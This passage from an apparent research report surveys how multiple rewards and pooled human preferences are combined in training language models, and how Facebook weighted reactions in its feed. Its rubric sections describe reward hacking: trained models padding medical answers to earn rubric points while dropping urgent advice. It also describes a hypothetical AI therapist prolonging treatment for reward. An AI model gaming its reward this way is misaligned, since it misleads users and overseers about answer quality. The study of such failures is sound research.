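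Other groups have found smaller gains or none. He, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *SAW*, repeated the tool-calling experiment with a newer version of the test. GDPO scored 33.8% to GRPO's 32.6% on the smaller model, but 35.6% to GRPO's 36.3% on the larger one. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a report by practitioners, describes four variants of GDPO that all failed to beat their team's existing method, which made the other marks depend on correctness. One variant ran out of memory and another was unstable, so not every failure counts against the idea.

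### Changing the weights or separating the policies

A designer who cares more about correctness might lower the weight on length. Liu and colleagues found that cutting it from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 hardly changed how often answers ran over the length limit. The effect was clear only at 0.25.

A rough calculation, ignoring normalisation, suggests why. If being right earns 1 and being short earns another w, a long answer is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of being right by more than w. That is impossible when w is 1. When w is 0.5, the longer reasoning has to add more than 50 percentage points, which it is likely to do on few questions.

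He et al. instead adjust the weights during training, out of concern that models master some rewards sooner than others. Once nearly every rollout earns about the same score on a reward, the remaining differences are mostly noise, but GDPO scales them up to the size of real signal. In one of their examples, differences of 0.05 in a nearly mastered reward become advantages of up to 1.41 and change which rollout ranks higher.

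SAW weights each reward by its standard deviation divided by its mean across the batch. Adding it to GDPO raised tool-calling accuracy from 33.8% to 34.0% on the smaller model and from 35.6% to 36.6% on the larger one. For a 0-or-1 mark that is equally common in the group and the batch, the combined formula makes the value of earning the mark proportional to 1/q, where q is the share of responses that earn it. This stops a nearly universal mark from dominating, but the trade-off between marks still depends on how rare each one is. Designers can also multiply in weights for their own priorities.

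Liang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies*, train a separate policy for each reward and combine the policies when the model generates text. The policies share one network, and a short learned prefix selects which one to use. At each step, the method takes a weighted sum of the policies' scores for every possible next token, and the user can change the weights without retraining. The method also learns a policy for answers that do badly on any of the rewards, and subtracts that policy's scores.

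On GPQA, the set of difficult science questions, DeepSeek-R1-1.5B gave answers that were both right and well formatted 28.4% of the time with this method, compared with 8.7% with GDPO and 6.3% with GRPO. With Qwen2.5-3B, the three methods were close, at 28.6%, 26.8% and 27.5% respectively.

Separate policies do not remove the exchange rate between rewards. Liang and colleagues' derivation shows that, under a KL penalty, multiplying together the ideal policies for the individual rewards gives exactly the ideal policy for their weighted sum. The policy for failures, not the separate training, makes it harder to compensate for a bad mark. Separate training may still reduce interference between the rewards.

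In *General Preference Reinforcement Learning*, Umer, Mohsin and colleagues (2026) use a reward model that scores several learned dimensions of quality, and they normalise each dimension separately. To prevent one dimension from dominating, they reduce its weight and raise the KL penalty if it comes to account for much more of the variation between answers than it did at the start. Llama-3-8B-Instruct trained this way had a length-adjusted win rate of 56.5% on AlpacaEval 2.0, compared with 41.9% for GRPO with a single-score reward model. Because the two methods also use different kinds of reward model, the monitoring may not explain the whole gain.

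### Making one mark depend on another

The last two rows of the AIME table show a more direct remedy, in which the length mark counts only if the answer is right. With both marks worth 1, a short right answer earns 2, a long right answer earns 1 and any wrong answer earns 0. A long answer is therefore worthwhile if it more than doubles the chance of being right, and lowering the weight on length gradually reduces the improvement required. Liu and colleagues found that the weight had a more predictable effect once the length mark depended on a right answer. With GDPO, the model was also more accurate after training than before.

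The same idea can apply to several marks at once. *StructReward* (2026) trains a model to reason about images with the reward

0.10 · format + 0.25 · right + 0.75 · right · steps · (1 + 0.15 · consistent),

where "steps" measures how well the reasoning matches a reference solution and "consistent" checks that the final step agrees with the stated answer. A wrong answer can earn at most 0.10, however good its steps look.

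This condition protects correctness in any single answer, but not on average. A method that is always right but matches none of the reference steps earns 0.35. A method that is right only 30% of the time, but gets full marks for steps and consistency when it is right, averages 0.43. A policy that can use either method therefore earns more from the one that is right less often. Conditions also remove guidance on the hardest problems, because a length reward that requires correctness is zero for every rollout when none of them is right.

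A badly written condition can penalise progress. *EvoIdeator* (2026) trains a model to propose scientific ideas using five primary items, such as feasibility, and four secondary ones. As published, its rule counts all satisfied items if fewer than four primary ones are satisfied, and only the primary ones otherwise. An idea that satisfied three primary items and all four secondary ones would earn 7, but satisfying the other two primary items as well would lower its reward to 5.

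Jang, Campos and Qi (2026), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective On-Policy Distillation*, build the priorities into the training method instead. They train a specialist model for each aim, then teach a single model from all of them under a strict order of priority that does not allow conciseness to improve at the expense of correctness. With four specialists, the single model kept about 90% of the specialists' gains in accuracy and sound reasoning, compared with about 57% for the next best method tested.

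### Rubrics and easy marks

A rubric may have dozens of items, so a policy can miss the important one and make up the points on others. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) studies this in medical advice by training Qwen3-4B on rubrics and scoring its answers in two ways. "Coverage" is the score on detailed checklists like those used in training. "Appropriateness" is the score on separate items that doctors wrote, such as whether an answer states clearly that someone needs emergency care.

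Training raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 but lowered appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. The trained model's answers were about four times as long as the untrained model's. Given only "My baby has a fever", it produced more than 10,000 characters and met neither of the doctors' two criteria. Two other language models compared answers without a rubric. One chose the untrained model's answer in about 66% of pairs, and the other in about 94%. Language models did all the scoring, though the appropriateness items came from doctors.

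The incentive was visible before training. The researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical questions and recorded how the reward changed. Mentioning a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9 points, which is practically no penalty because a simple paraphrase changed the reward by about one point.

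They then trained the model with the same items but combined them differently, and also tried changes that kept the sum.

| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Sum of the items | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Sum with different weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Sum with half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Groups of items that must all hold | 34.9 | 33.8 |
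| One overall score for the whole list | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |

Grouping the items recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness without changing their wording. If a group contains two easy items that the model satisfies 90% of the time and a hard one that it satisfies 20% of the time, an equally weighted sum gives the same expected reward for improving any of them by one percentage point. But if the group earns reward only when all three are satisfied, and the items are independent, a one-point improvement on the hard item raises the group's success rate by 0.81 points, compared with 0.18 for an easy item.

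ProRubric, the paper's own method, rewrites each group as a single description and adds a condition that makes the group fail outright, such as delaying urgent care. The reward still sums the groups, so extra material can still raise it. After training with ProRubric, the model's answers averaged 9,800 characters, up from 3,000, and their appropriateness stayed well below the untrained model's.

With the ordinary sum, appropriateness fell by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but rose by 16.0 in creative and other writing. The researchers could not fully explain the rise. Items in science often require a derivation, so naming the right concept alone usually earned nothing, but the reward still encouraged extra material.

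Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found the same reversal and attributed more of it to the rubric items. In their medical run with an accurate training judge, strong judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but the same judges preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they didn't. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.1 points, while factual correctness fell by 0.9 and conciseness by 2.9.

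About 90% of the rubric weight was for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer. The model satisfied 27.6% of this weight before training and 42.5% afterwards. For items that checked for errors or unwanted content, the figure fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Rubrics tend to leave out ways an answer can be misleading or bloated because they are hard to list in full. Mahmoud and colleagues note that their evidence is correlational. Both explanations could be true, since changing how the items combine recovered well under half of the loss in medicine.

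### Whether finer rubrics help

More detailed items do not necessarily make a better reward. In the medical experiment, one overall score for the list did better than the sum of the item scores. But a reward can also be too coarse. When ProRubric merged all its item groups into one, every rollout got the same reward in about two thirds of the rollout groups, so those groups gave no training signal. Appropriateness stayed at 36.9, but coverage fell from 35.0 to 33.5. In science, grouping the original items without rewriting them recovered at most 3.2 points of the loss, while grouping and rewriting them recovered 7.5.

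Grouping items also depends on the judge noticing when one is missing. Mahmoud and colleagues examined about 53,000 cases in which the training judge credited an item that three stronger models all rejected. The most common error, at 33%, was accepting an answer that met only part of a combined requirement. The share of newly earned medical credits that the stronger models rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training with a weak judge, but stayed between 15% and 21% with a better one.

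*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) looked at generic items, such as "well-organized", that recur across many prompts. One formatting habit can satisfy such an item on every prompt where it appears. In the paper's medical run with Qwen3-8B, the training judge's score rose to 72%, while a stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% and then fell.

The remedy is to hide a random 30% to 50% of the items at each training step, hiding the same items for every answer to a prompt. Late in training, hiding about half of the items raised the average score from the stronger judge from 28.2% to 30.1% in medicine and from 50.4% to 57.4% in science. Giving more weight to the items that best distinguished the answers did worse than the ordinary sum.

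Hiding items barely changed the peak scores. In both subjects, stopping ordinary training at its peak would have given a better score than the late average with hidden items. Finding that peak requires a reliable outside signal, and the stronger judge cost at least 20 times as much per token. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper signal. They put the rubric in the prompt, have the model write answers, and measure how much less likely those answers are under the same model without the rubric. In all four of their main runs, this gap was smallest within 100 training steps of the point where the stronger judges' scores peaked.

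*MetaRubric* (2026) instead revises the rubric items during training, based on the policy's errors. This process can add a check for padding or unsupported claims once they appear, but only if it identifies them as faults.

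## Human ratings: different people and different aims in one score

The rubrics in the previous section were lists that somebody had written and weighted. Nobody can write such a list for qualities like tact, so developers often ask people which of two answers they prefer. The developers then train a reward model to predict these choices and use its scores as the reward. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

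The usual reward model gives each answer a score r and assumes that a rater prefers answer A to answer B with probability

σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

In the Bradley–Terry model, two options with equal scores are equally likely to be chosen, and an option whose score is 2 higher has an 88% chance of being chosen. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

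Each record contains the prompt, the two answers and the winner, but not who chose it or which aim they applied. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) adds that a choice shows neither how strong a preference is nor whether it reflects personal taste or a view of the public good. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that the standard fit treats disagreement as noise around one shared judgement. An even split gives the two answers equal scores whether the raters are indifferent or hold strong opposing preferences.

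### Ranking answers by wins

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that influences a choice but is missing from the reward model's input. They prove that, with hidden context, a reward model fitted in the standard way ranks answers by their Borda count, a measure used in voting. An answer's Borda count is the probability that a random rater prefers it to a random alternative.

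The proof is short if there is unlimited data and the model can give every answer its own score. At the best fit, the derivative with respect to each score is zero. For answer A, this means

average of σ(r(A) − r(y)) = average of P(A beats y),

where both averages run over the alternatives y. The right-hand side is A's Borda count. The left-hand side rises with r(A), so a higher Borda count always means a higher score.

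Suppose two thirds of raters gain 1 from answer A and nothing from B, while the other third gain 10 from B and nothing from A. B's average benefit is 3.33 and A's is 0.67. If everyone picks the answer that benefits them, A wins two thirds of the comparisons and scores ln 2, or about 0.69, more than B. With a KL penalty of β = 0.1, training then multiplies the odds of A over B by about 1,000.

More comparisons would not correct this. If B were worth only 1 to the minority, its average benefit would be 0.33 and A would be the better answer, but the raters would make the same choices. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average benefit from comparisons like these.

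Inconsistent choices can partly reveal how strongly people prefer an option, because people who care little choose more erratically. If each rater in the example follows the Bradley–Terry formula, with their own benefits as the scores, members of the majority pick A only 73% of the time, and B wins 51% of all comparisons. But with a slightly larger majority, A wins most comparisons. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) describes a population where 70% of users gain 1 from an option and the other 30% lose. The option wins at least 51% of comparisons, however large those losses are.

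The standard fit ranks answers by average benefit if hidden context adds the same kind of independent variation to every answer, but it can rank them wrongly when people disagree much more about some answers than others. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. A chatbot trained on its users' choices mentions the grant less often, which saves most users a little time but deprives a few of information they need to afford college.

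Borda counts also encourage tactical voting. A rater can help a favourite answer by voting for a worse answer over the favourite's closest rival.

### The influence of the other answers

An answer's Borda count depends on what raters compare it with. In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) give an example with two equally common types of user. One type values three answers at 6, 1 and 4, and the other values them at 3, 9 and 4. The second answer has the highest average, at 5. If the third answer makes up 2% of the answers in the comparisons and the other two are equally common, the fitted reward ranks the second answer highest, but if the third answer's share rises to 4%, it ranks the first highest, even with unlimited data. The first answer gains from the change because it beats the third in 57% of comparisons, while the second answer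 does so in only 52%.

Language models often produce many paraphrases of the same answer, and Halpern and colleagues note that the number of paraphrases in the data can change the rewards in a similar way.

The Borda rule also favours compromises. In another example from Shirali and colleagues, a third of users value a long summary at 4, a medium one at 1 and a short one at 0. Another third have the long and short values reversed, and the rest value the medium summary at 1 and the others at 0. The long and short summaries each average 1.33, compared with 1 for the medium one. But if people always choose the summary they value more, the medium one wins two thirds of its comparisons against either of the others. With Bradley–Terry noise, it wins only 50.3% of these comparisons but still ranks first. Whether this is a fault depends on the designer's aims. A compromise avoids strong objections,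 but critics complain that the rule rewards blandness.

Many developers replace the raters' votes on each pair of answers with the majority's choice before fitting the reward, so a 51% majority counts as much as a unanimous one. According to Halpern and colleagues, the fitted reward then follows a different voting rule, Copeland's, which ranks answers by how many head-to-head contests they win.

### Helpfulness and harmlessness in one model

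Hidden context can also be the aim raters were following. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this with HH-RLHF, a dataset of conversations with a chatbot. Raters chose the more helpful and honest answer in half of the comparisons and the less harmful one in the other half. The researchers trained reward models on each half and on both together.

They then gave the models pairs of answers to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into a harmful response. One answer in each pair was safe and the other harmful. They also measured how often the models agreed with raters about which answer to an ordinary prompt was more helpful.

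| Reward model | Training data | Preferred the harmful answer | Agreed on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and variance | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and variance, cautious | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, cautious | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

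The harmlessness model nearly always scored the safe answer higher, but it judged helpfulness no better than chance. The standard model, trained on both halves, scored the harmful answer higher in a quarter of cases, because harmful answers to these prompts are often more "helpful" than refusals. The researchers did not train a chatbot with these rewards, so the figures measure only what training would have encouraged.

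The last four rows use the paper's remedy, distributional preference learning, which predicts a range of scores for each answer. One version predicts a mean μ and a standard deviation s, and takes the probability that A beats B to be

Φ( (μ_A − μ_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The categorical version assigns probabilities to a fixed set of possible scores.

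The models became safer only when a cautious rule judged each answer by the 1st percentile of its predicted range. Suppose a harmful answer has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, while a refusal has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.3. Their 1st percentiles are −1.33 and −0.20, so the rule prefers the refusal despite its lower mean. The rule would also penalise a harmless answer that divides opinion.

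The predicted ranges can also show that a dataset mixes aims, even if nobody recorded those aims. In the mean-and-variance models, differences between answers explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data, 77% for the harmlessness data, and only 53% for the combined data.

Comparisons do not fully determine these ranges, however. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, point out that multiplying every mean and standard deviation by the same number leaves all the predicted choices unchanged. The cautious rule would still rank the answers to a single prompt the same way. But the scale could differ between prompts, so the standard deviations do not reliably show which prompts divide people most. If the data contains only two answers to a prompt, their win rate cannot show which one is divisive, and the model has to infer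 that from similar answers elsewhere in the data.

Fang and colleagues solve this by adding two rough quality labels to each answer, which record whether it passes a low threshold and a high one. For example, if an answer has an 84% chance of passing a threshold of 0 and a 50% chance of passing a threshold of 1, its mean must be 1 and its standard deviation about 1. Their method predicted preferences better than the alternatives on four datasets. But the labels came from other reward models and language-model judges, so they may reflect how those models pool people's views.

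### Steps rewarded as if they were goals

A single person's choice can also have more than one possible motive. Someone who picks vegetables over ice cream may like vegetables, or may dislike them and want to stay healthy. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) study what happens when a reward model does not separate a goal from a step towards it in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*.

The example has three states. The system starts in a common state with a reward of 0. Each attempt to leave succeeds with probability ε and takes the system to a step state, which has a reward of −1. It can stay there or move to the goal, which has a large reward, M. It always returns from the goal to the common state.

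Suppose M is 100 and ε is 0.01. A system that always moves on spends an average of 100 turns in the common state, one at the step and one at the goal. It earns an average of 99 every 102 turns, or about 0.97 per turn. Suppose the proxy mistakenly gives the step a reward of 5. Always moving on then earns a proxy reward of about 1.03 per turn, while staying at the step earns 5. A system that maximises the proxy therefore stays at the step forever and gets a true reward of −1 per turn, the lowest possible average.

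In this example, any proxy reward for the step above 0.99, which is less than 1% of the reward for the goal, traps the system. The threshold is low because the system has to wait a long time before it can reach the goal again. If it could always leave the common state at the first attempt, the step's reward would have to exceed 50 to trap it.

The paper's first theorem concerns proxies that blend each state's true reward with its value, the expected future reward under the best policy from that state. For any fixed weight w above zero on value, the system gets stuck once M is large enough and ε small enough. For example, the proof covers w = 0.1 if M is above 900 and ε is below 0.033. The theorem applies only to this three-state world, and it assumes that the designer cares about the long-run average reward and that the system finds the best policy for the proxy.

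A second theorem shows how human choices could produce such a proxy. It assumes that raters compare single moves from the same starting state and judge each move by everything it leads to, while the model is fitted as if they considered only immediate reward. With unlimited data and enough comparisons to link all the states, the learned reward for each state equals that state's value plus a constant. In the numerical example, the learned reward would be 0 for the common state, 97.1 for the step and 99.0 for the goal, and a system trained on it would stay at the step.

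Marklund and colleagues see the same pattern in a 2018 experiment by Ibarz and colleagues with the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, in which the player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key. An agent trained on a learned reward stayed on the top rung. It could stay there indefinitely, but reaching the goal would have ended the game. Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist that keeps getting a patient to resist a compulsion for a minute at a time. Curing the patient would end the sessions, so the therapist would stop receiving reward.

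Marklund and colleagues expect real learned rewards to be messier than the exact blend in their definition. They also mention a safe way to reward progress that Ng and colleagues published in 1999. It rewards the change in a state's estimated value, so a system that stays at the step gets no further bonus.

### How much average benefit pooling can lose

In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) calculate how far a policy trained on pooled choices can fall short of the best average benefit. Their measure, distortion, is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average benefit to the average the trained policy achieves. Benefits run from 0 to 1, and each user prefers A to B with probability σ(k(u(A) − u(B))), where u is that user's benefit. A higher k means more consistent choices.

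If each user makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(k/2) · (1 + e^(−k)) / (1 − e^(−k)),

even with infinitely many users. For example, suppose k is 5, and 20% of users gain 1 from answer A and nothing from any other answer. The remaining 80% gain 0.1 from every answer except A. The minority almost always picks A, while the majority picks against it only 62% of the time. A therefore wins half of its comparisons, as does every other answer, and the data cannot show that A is special. But its average benefit is 0.20, compared with 0.08 for the others.

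The table compares this limit with the most that standard RLHF can lose without a KL penalty.

| k | Chance of choosing a benefit of 1 over 0 | Best possible guarantee | Upper bound for RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

Keeping the policy close to the reference model can make RLHF's worst case grow exponentially with k. This can happen when a reward model learns mostly from comparisons with an answer that the reference model hardly ever gives. Suppose k = 5 and 2.5% of users gain 1 from answer B and nothing from A or C, while the rest gain 1 from C, 0.2 from A and nothing from B. B then beats C in 3.1% of comparisons, and A beats C in 3.0%. If nearly all of the sampled answers are C, the reward model gives B a higher reward than A, though A would beat B in 71% of direct comparisons.

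This would not matter if the policy could give answer C. But if the reference model almost never produces C, a limit on how far the policy may move from that model leaves only A and B. RLHF picks B, which has an average benefit of 0.025, when A would have given 0.195.

An alternative, Nash learning from human feedback, looks for a policy whose answers win at least half the time against those of any other policy within the limit. It doesn't convert choices into scores. Gölz and colleagues prove that its distortion never exceeds the best possible guarantee, with or without the limit. These are all worst-case results, so they don't show how much benefit a typical RLHF model loses.

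Aouad and colleagues keep the reward model but change how they fit it. They show that, under certain assumptions, the standard fit weights each user by how variable their choices are, so people with very strong preferences get almost no weight. Their alternative, the sign estimator, depends only on whether the model ranks each pair of answers as the rater did, not on the size of the score difference. With unlimited data, it ranks answers by average benefit if users' departures from the average are symmetric. In simulations with users modelled on real people, it reduced disagreement with the population's average preferences from 12% to 8%.

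The sign estimator does not fix the paper's own example, in which 70% of people gain a little and 30% lose a lot. Opinion in that example is lopsided, so the symmetry condition fails and the majority's choice still wins.

### Separate rewards for groups and aims

If a developer knows which group a user belongs to, they can give different groups different answers. Training a separate model for each group is simple when nobody belongs to more than one group. But ten overlapping groups, such as parents, older people and experts, can produce 1,024 combinations, many with hardly any data.

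*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) avoids splitting the data this way. Its method keeps one policy for each group and gives each user a weighted mixture of the policies for all the groups they belong to. One comparison from a parent who is also an expert therefore updates both groups' policies. If each group has enough data, the method guarantees every group the same worst-case distortion that Nash learning guarantees the population as a whole.

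The researchers tested the new method with ratings of four coffees from 3,369 people, using one simulated comparison per person and six overlapping groups. The average distortion for the worst-off group was 1.08, against 1.28 for Nash learning on the pooled data. Serving coffees at random gave 1.12, so pooled training was worse for the worst-off group than no training. With language-model ratings of six answers to the question "Why is the sky blue?", the figures were 1.07 for the new method and 1.36 for pooled Nash learning. Both tests used a short list of options and groups that the researchers had chosen after looking at part of the data.

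Other methods start from a shared reward model. *PAFO* (2026) trains one on everyone's choices, which mostly captures the majority's preferences, and then trains a copy further on each minority group's data. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026) builds models for individual countries, filtering out comparisons on which a country's raters agree with a global reward model. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) learns a small set of shared reward functions and gives each rater their own weights on them.

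Separating aims is usually harder than it was in the HH-RLHF experiment, where the dataset recorded which aim each rater was following. A developer with separate models for helpfulness and harmlessness must also decide how to combine them, which raises the same problems as the explicit sums in the previous section. The multi-dimensional reward model that Umer and colleagues use does not need labels for the raters' aims. It can also represent circular preferences, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, which a single score cannot.

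Many of these methods require a record of who made each choice, which developers often do not publish. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) reports that developers of major models have almost stopped describing their raters' backgrounds since 2022. The public dataset HelpSteer2 originally gave only the average of its raters' scores but now includes the individual scores.

### Reasons to pool

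Pooling is simple, requires no personal information about raters, and has worked well on tasks where people largely agree. It also uses data efficiently. Shirali and colleagues studied methods that train a policy directly on choices, without a reward model. Such a method can reliably find the best policy for the average user only if it discards every pair on which types of user disagree, even when every type judges every pair. If five types each chose at random, they would agree on about 6% of pairs. Individual reward models avoid discarding the rest but need more compute to train and more storage.

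A single policy may also be the right aim. The system may not know what type of user it is serving, and Shirali and colleagues note that a widely accepted standard of truth or safety can matter more than individual taste.

Researchers have also not agreed on how much each person should count. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) argues that different kinds of judgement call for different treatment of raters, but leaves open how to weight the separate reward models that might result. Shirali and colleagues favour the plain average of users' benefits, since unequal weights would need a strong justification. But an average gives more influence to people with extreme preferences, which Siththaranjan and colleagues warn could be dangerous. The Borda rule limits that influence, but it gave too little weight to the students who needed the Pell Grant.

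Pooled training still gives people who supply more comparisons more influence on the scores. If high-income students provide 80% of the comparisons about college advice, they get 80% of the votes on whether the chatbot should mention the grant.

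## User reactions in deployed products: Facebook's ranking and GPT-4o

The raters in the previous section knew they were judging answers. People who use a social network or a chatbot usually click a reaction in passing, perhaps to comfort a friend or thank the program, and the company may use that click to decide what they see next. Clicks cost almost nothing to collect, but the same click can stand for several different judgements. Facebook had this problem with its news feed, and OpenAI had it with a 2025 update to ChatGPT.

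### How Facebook scored posts

Facebook (2021) has described how its feed works. The system gathers the posts that a user's friends, groups and pages have shared, on average more than 1,000 a day, and a light model cuts them to about 500. Neural networks then predict how likely the user is to like each post, comment on it, share it and so on. The system adds up these predictions:

V = w₁Y₁ + w₂Y₂ + … + w_kY_k,

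where Y_k is the predicted probability of action k and w_k is its weight. Posts with the highest V go to the top, after a final pass that mixes different types of content. In the terms of this report, the predictions are the features and V is the coarse reward. The system picks high-scoring posts instead of learning to write them, but the people who write posts can learn what gets shown.

Facebook added "love", "haha", "wow", "sad" and "angry" buttons in February 2016. Krug (2016) explained in *What the Reactions Launch Means for News Feed* that the company would at first treat each reaction the same as a like, as a sign that the user wanted more posts of that type. The company hoped to learn separate weights over time.

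In January 2018 Facebook announced a larger change, in which the feed would favour posts that start conversations, especially among friends and family (Mosseri, 2018, *Bringing People Closer Together*). Mark Zuckerberg, the company's chief executive, cited research suggesting that passively consuming media was worse for people's well-being than interacting with others.

The company also had a business motive. Metz reports in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs* that users were liking, commenting and resharing less in late 2017, and that Facebook quickly drew up a new metric that December, called "meaningful social interactions", or MSI.

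Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, give the point values from internal documents. A like earned 1 point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text earned 5, and a "significant" comment earned 30. The document behind CBS News' *Liberals to "Moscow Mitch," conservatives to QAnon* gives 15 points for a comment and 30 for one with a photo, video or link. Multipliers adjusted the points for how closely the people were connected. All emoji reactions counted equally, so an angry face earned as much as a heart and five times as much as a like.

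Suppose a user has a 20% chance of liking a friend's holiday photo and no chance of reacting any other way. The user also has a 2% chance of liking a divisive political post and a 6% chance of clicking the angry face. If we treat the internal points as the ranker's weights, the photo scores 0.20 and the political post scores 0.02 + 5 × 0.06 = 0.32. The photo would rank higher only if an angry face were worth less than 3 points.

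Before the launch, an employee asked on an internal message board whether the heavier weight would make the feed more controversial. The employee wrote that news of someone buying a coffee might get a few likes, while a story about one political figure punching another would get angry faces and wider distribution. Colleagues replied that this was possible, but that the company was working to avoid promoting "engagement bait".

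### Which posts drew anger

Pew Research Center studied 465,864 Facebook posts by members of Congress from February 2016 to the end of 2017 and found that confrontational posts were more likely to draw angry reactions. Angry faces made up 2% of reactions before the 2016 election and 6% afterwards.

In November 2019 a Facebook researcher wrote that angry faces, "haha" reactions and shares were much more frequent on low-quality news, toxic political posts and health misinformation, including anti-vaccine content. An internal report from July 2020 found that the more "haha" reactions a political or social post received, the less likely its viewers were to consider it trustworthy, important or good for their community. "Haha" was still the most common reaction to such posts.

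An angry face can mean that the user objects to the post or shares its author's outrage. Zuckerberg had once told a user who asked for a dislike button to use the angry face. In December 2019 a researcher pointed out internally that this would have the opposite effect, because the ranking would show the user more posts of the same kind. The researcher said an angry face counted four times as much as a like, not five.

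Comments had the same fault and earned more points. According to another internal report described by CBS News, people who commented to complain about a post did not realise that the ranking counted their comments as meaningful engagement and would show them similar posts.

Publishers and political parties adapted to the new ranking. Hagey and Horwitz describe a 2018 email in which Jonah Peretti, the head of BuzzFeed, complained that divisive posts spread while self-care articles and animal stories struggled. A BuzzFeed post about things white people are supposedly guilty of saying drew 16,000 comments, many criticising the publisher or arguing about race. A Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from half negative to 80% negative because of the ranking. BuzzFeed and the party both had an interest in their own reach, but Facebook's researchers heard similar complaints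 from parties in Spain, Taiwan and India.

The new ranking met some of its aims. In tests in August 2018, it slowed the decline in comments and mostly increased the number of people using Facebook each day, although they spent less time there. Users also found posts from close connections more meaningful than those from distant acquaintances. But in surveys that summer, many users felt their feeds had got worse. The company's data scientists blamed much of this on how heavily the ranking weighted reshared material, so the angry face was only part of the problem.

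### Changing the weight of anger

Facebook lowered the weight in two steps.

| Date | Weight of an angry face | Weight of other emoji reactions |
|---|---|---|
| February 2016 | Same as a like | Same as a like |
| 2018 | 5 (a like was worth 1) | 5 |
| January 2020 | 1.5 | Still equal to anger |
| September 2020 | 0 | 1 for "wow", "sad" and "haha"; 2 for "love" and "care" |

In January 2020 Facebook kept the reactions equal because some staff were wary of valuing some emotions more than others. By that summer the evidence against the angry reaction had grown, and a proposal to drop it altogether was circulating.

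According to *How Facebook Fills the Feed*, a summary of the leaked documents, reducing the weight of the angry reaction limited the spread of low-quality news, misinformation and toxic posts. Surveys had also shown that users disliked getting angry faces on their own posts.

In the earlier example, the political post's score falls from 0.32 to 0.11 when anger's weight is 1.5, and to 0.02 when it is zero, both below the photo's 0.20. But if the post also has a 2% chance of drawing a hostile comment, and a comment earns 15 points, the post scores 0.32 even when anger's weight is zero. Setting that weight to zero separates angry faces from hearts but leaves hostile comments in the same cell as friendly ones.

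Facebook was slower to change how it weighted comments and shares. Staff proposed removing a boost for posts that the system predicted would draw comments and shares along a chain of reshares. Early tests on political and health posts reduced false content, and Facebook removed the boost for those categories in spring 2020. Hagey and Horwitz report that Zuckerberg was unwilling to extend the change if it materially reduced MSI. In 2021 the company began expanding tests that gave less weight to how likely people were to comment on or share political posts.

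Facebook spokesman Andy Stone denied that a ranking change was the source of the world's divisions, which he said research had traced back to long before social media. Lars Backstrom, who oversaw the feed's ranking, said that people will find ways to exploit any optimisation and that the company had a team to limit the damage.

The internal studies cannot show how much the ranking itself contributed. They found that angry reactions and bad posts occurred together, which would happen even if the ranking ignored reactions. Measuring the ranking's effect requires a controlled test that compares what the ranking shows a user with what the same user would otherwise have seen.

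### Comparing engagement with stated wishes on Twitter

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, ran such a comparison on Twitter, now X. Twitter ranked posts by predicted actions such as replying and retweeting, much as Facebook did, though it has no angry-face reaction.

In February 2023, 806 American users installed a browser extension that recorded the first ten tweets Twitter's ranking would have shown them. The researchers also collected the ten latest tweets from the accounts each person followed. Participants then saw both sets in random order. For each tweet, they said how it made them feel and whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

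The table shows how the ranked tweets differed from the latest ones, in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed by the author, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader, all tweets | +0.27 |
| Hostility towards the reader's political opponents or own side | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about political opponents | −0.17 |
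| Wanting to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
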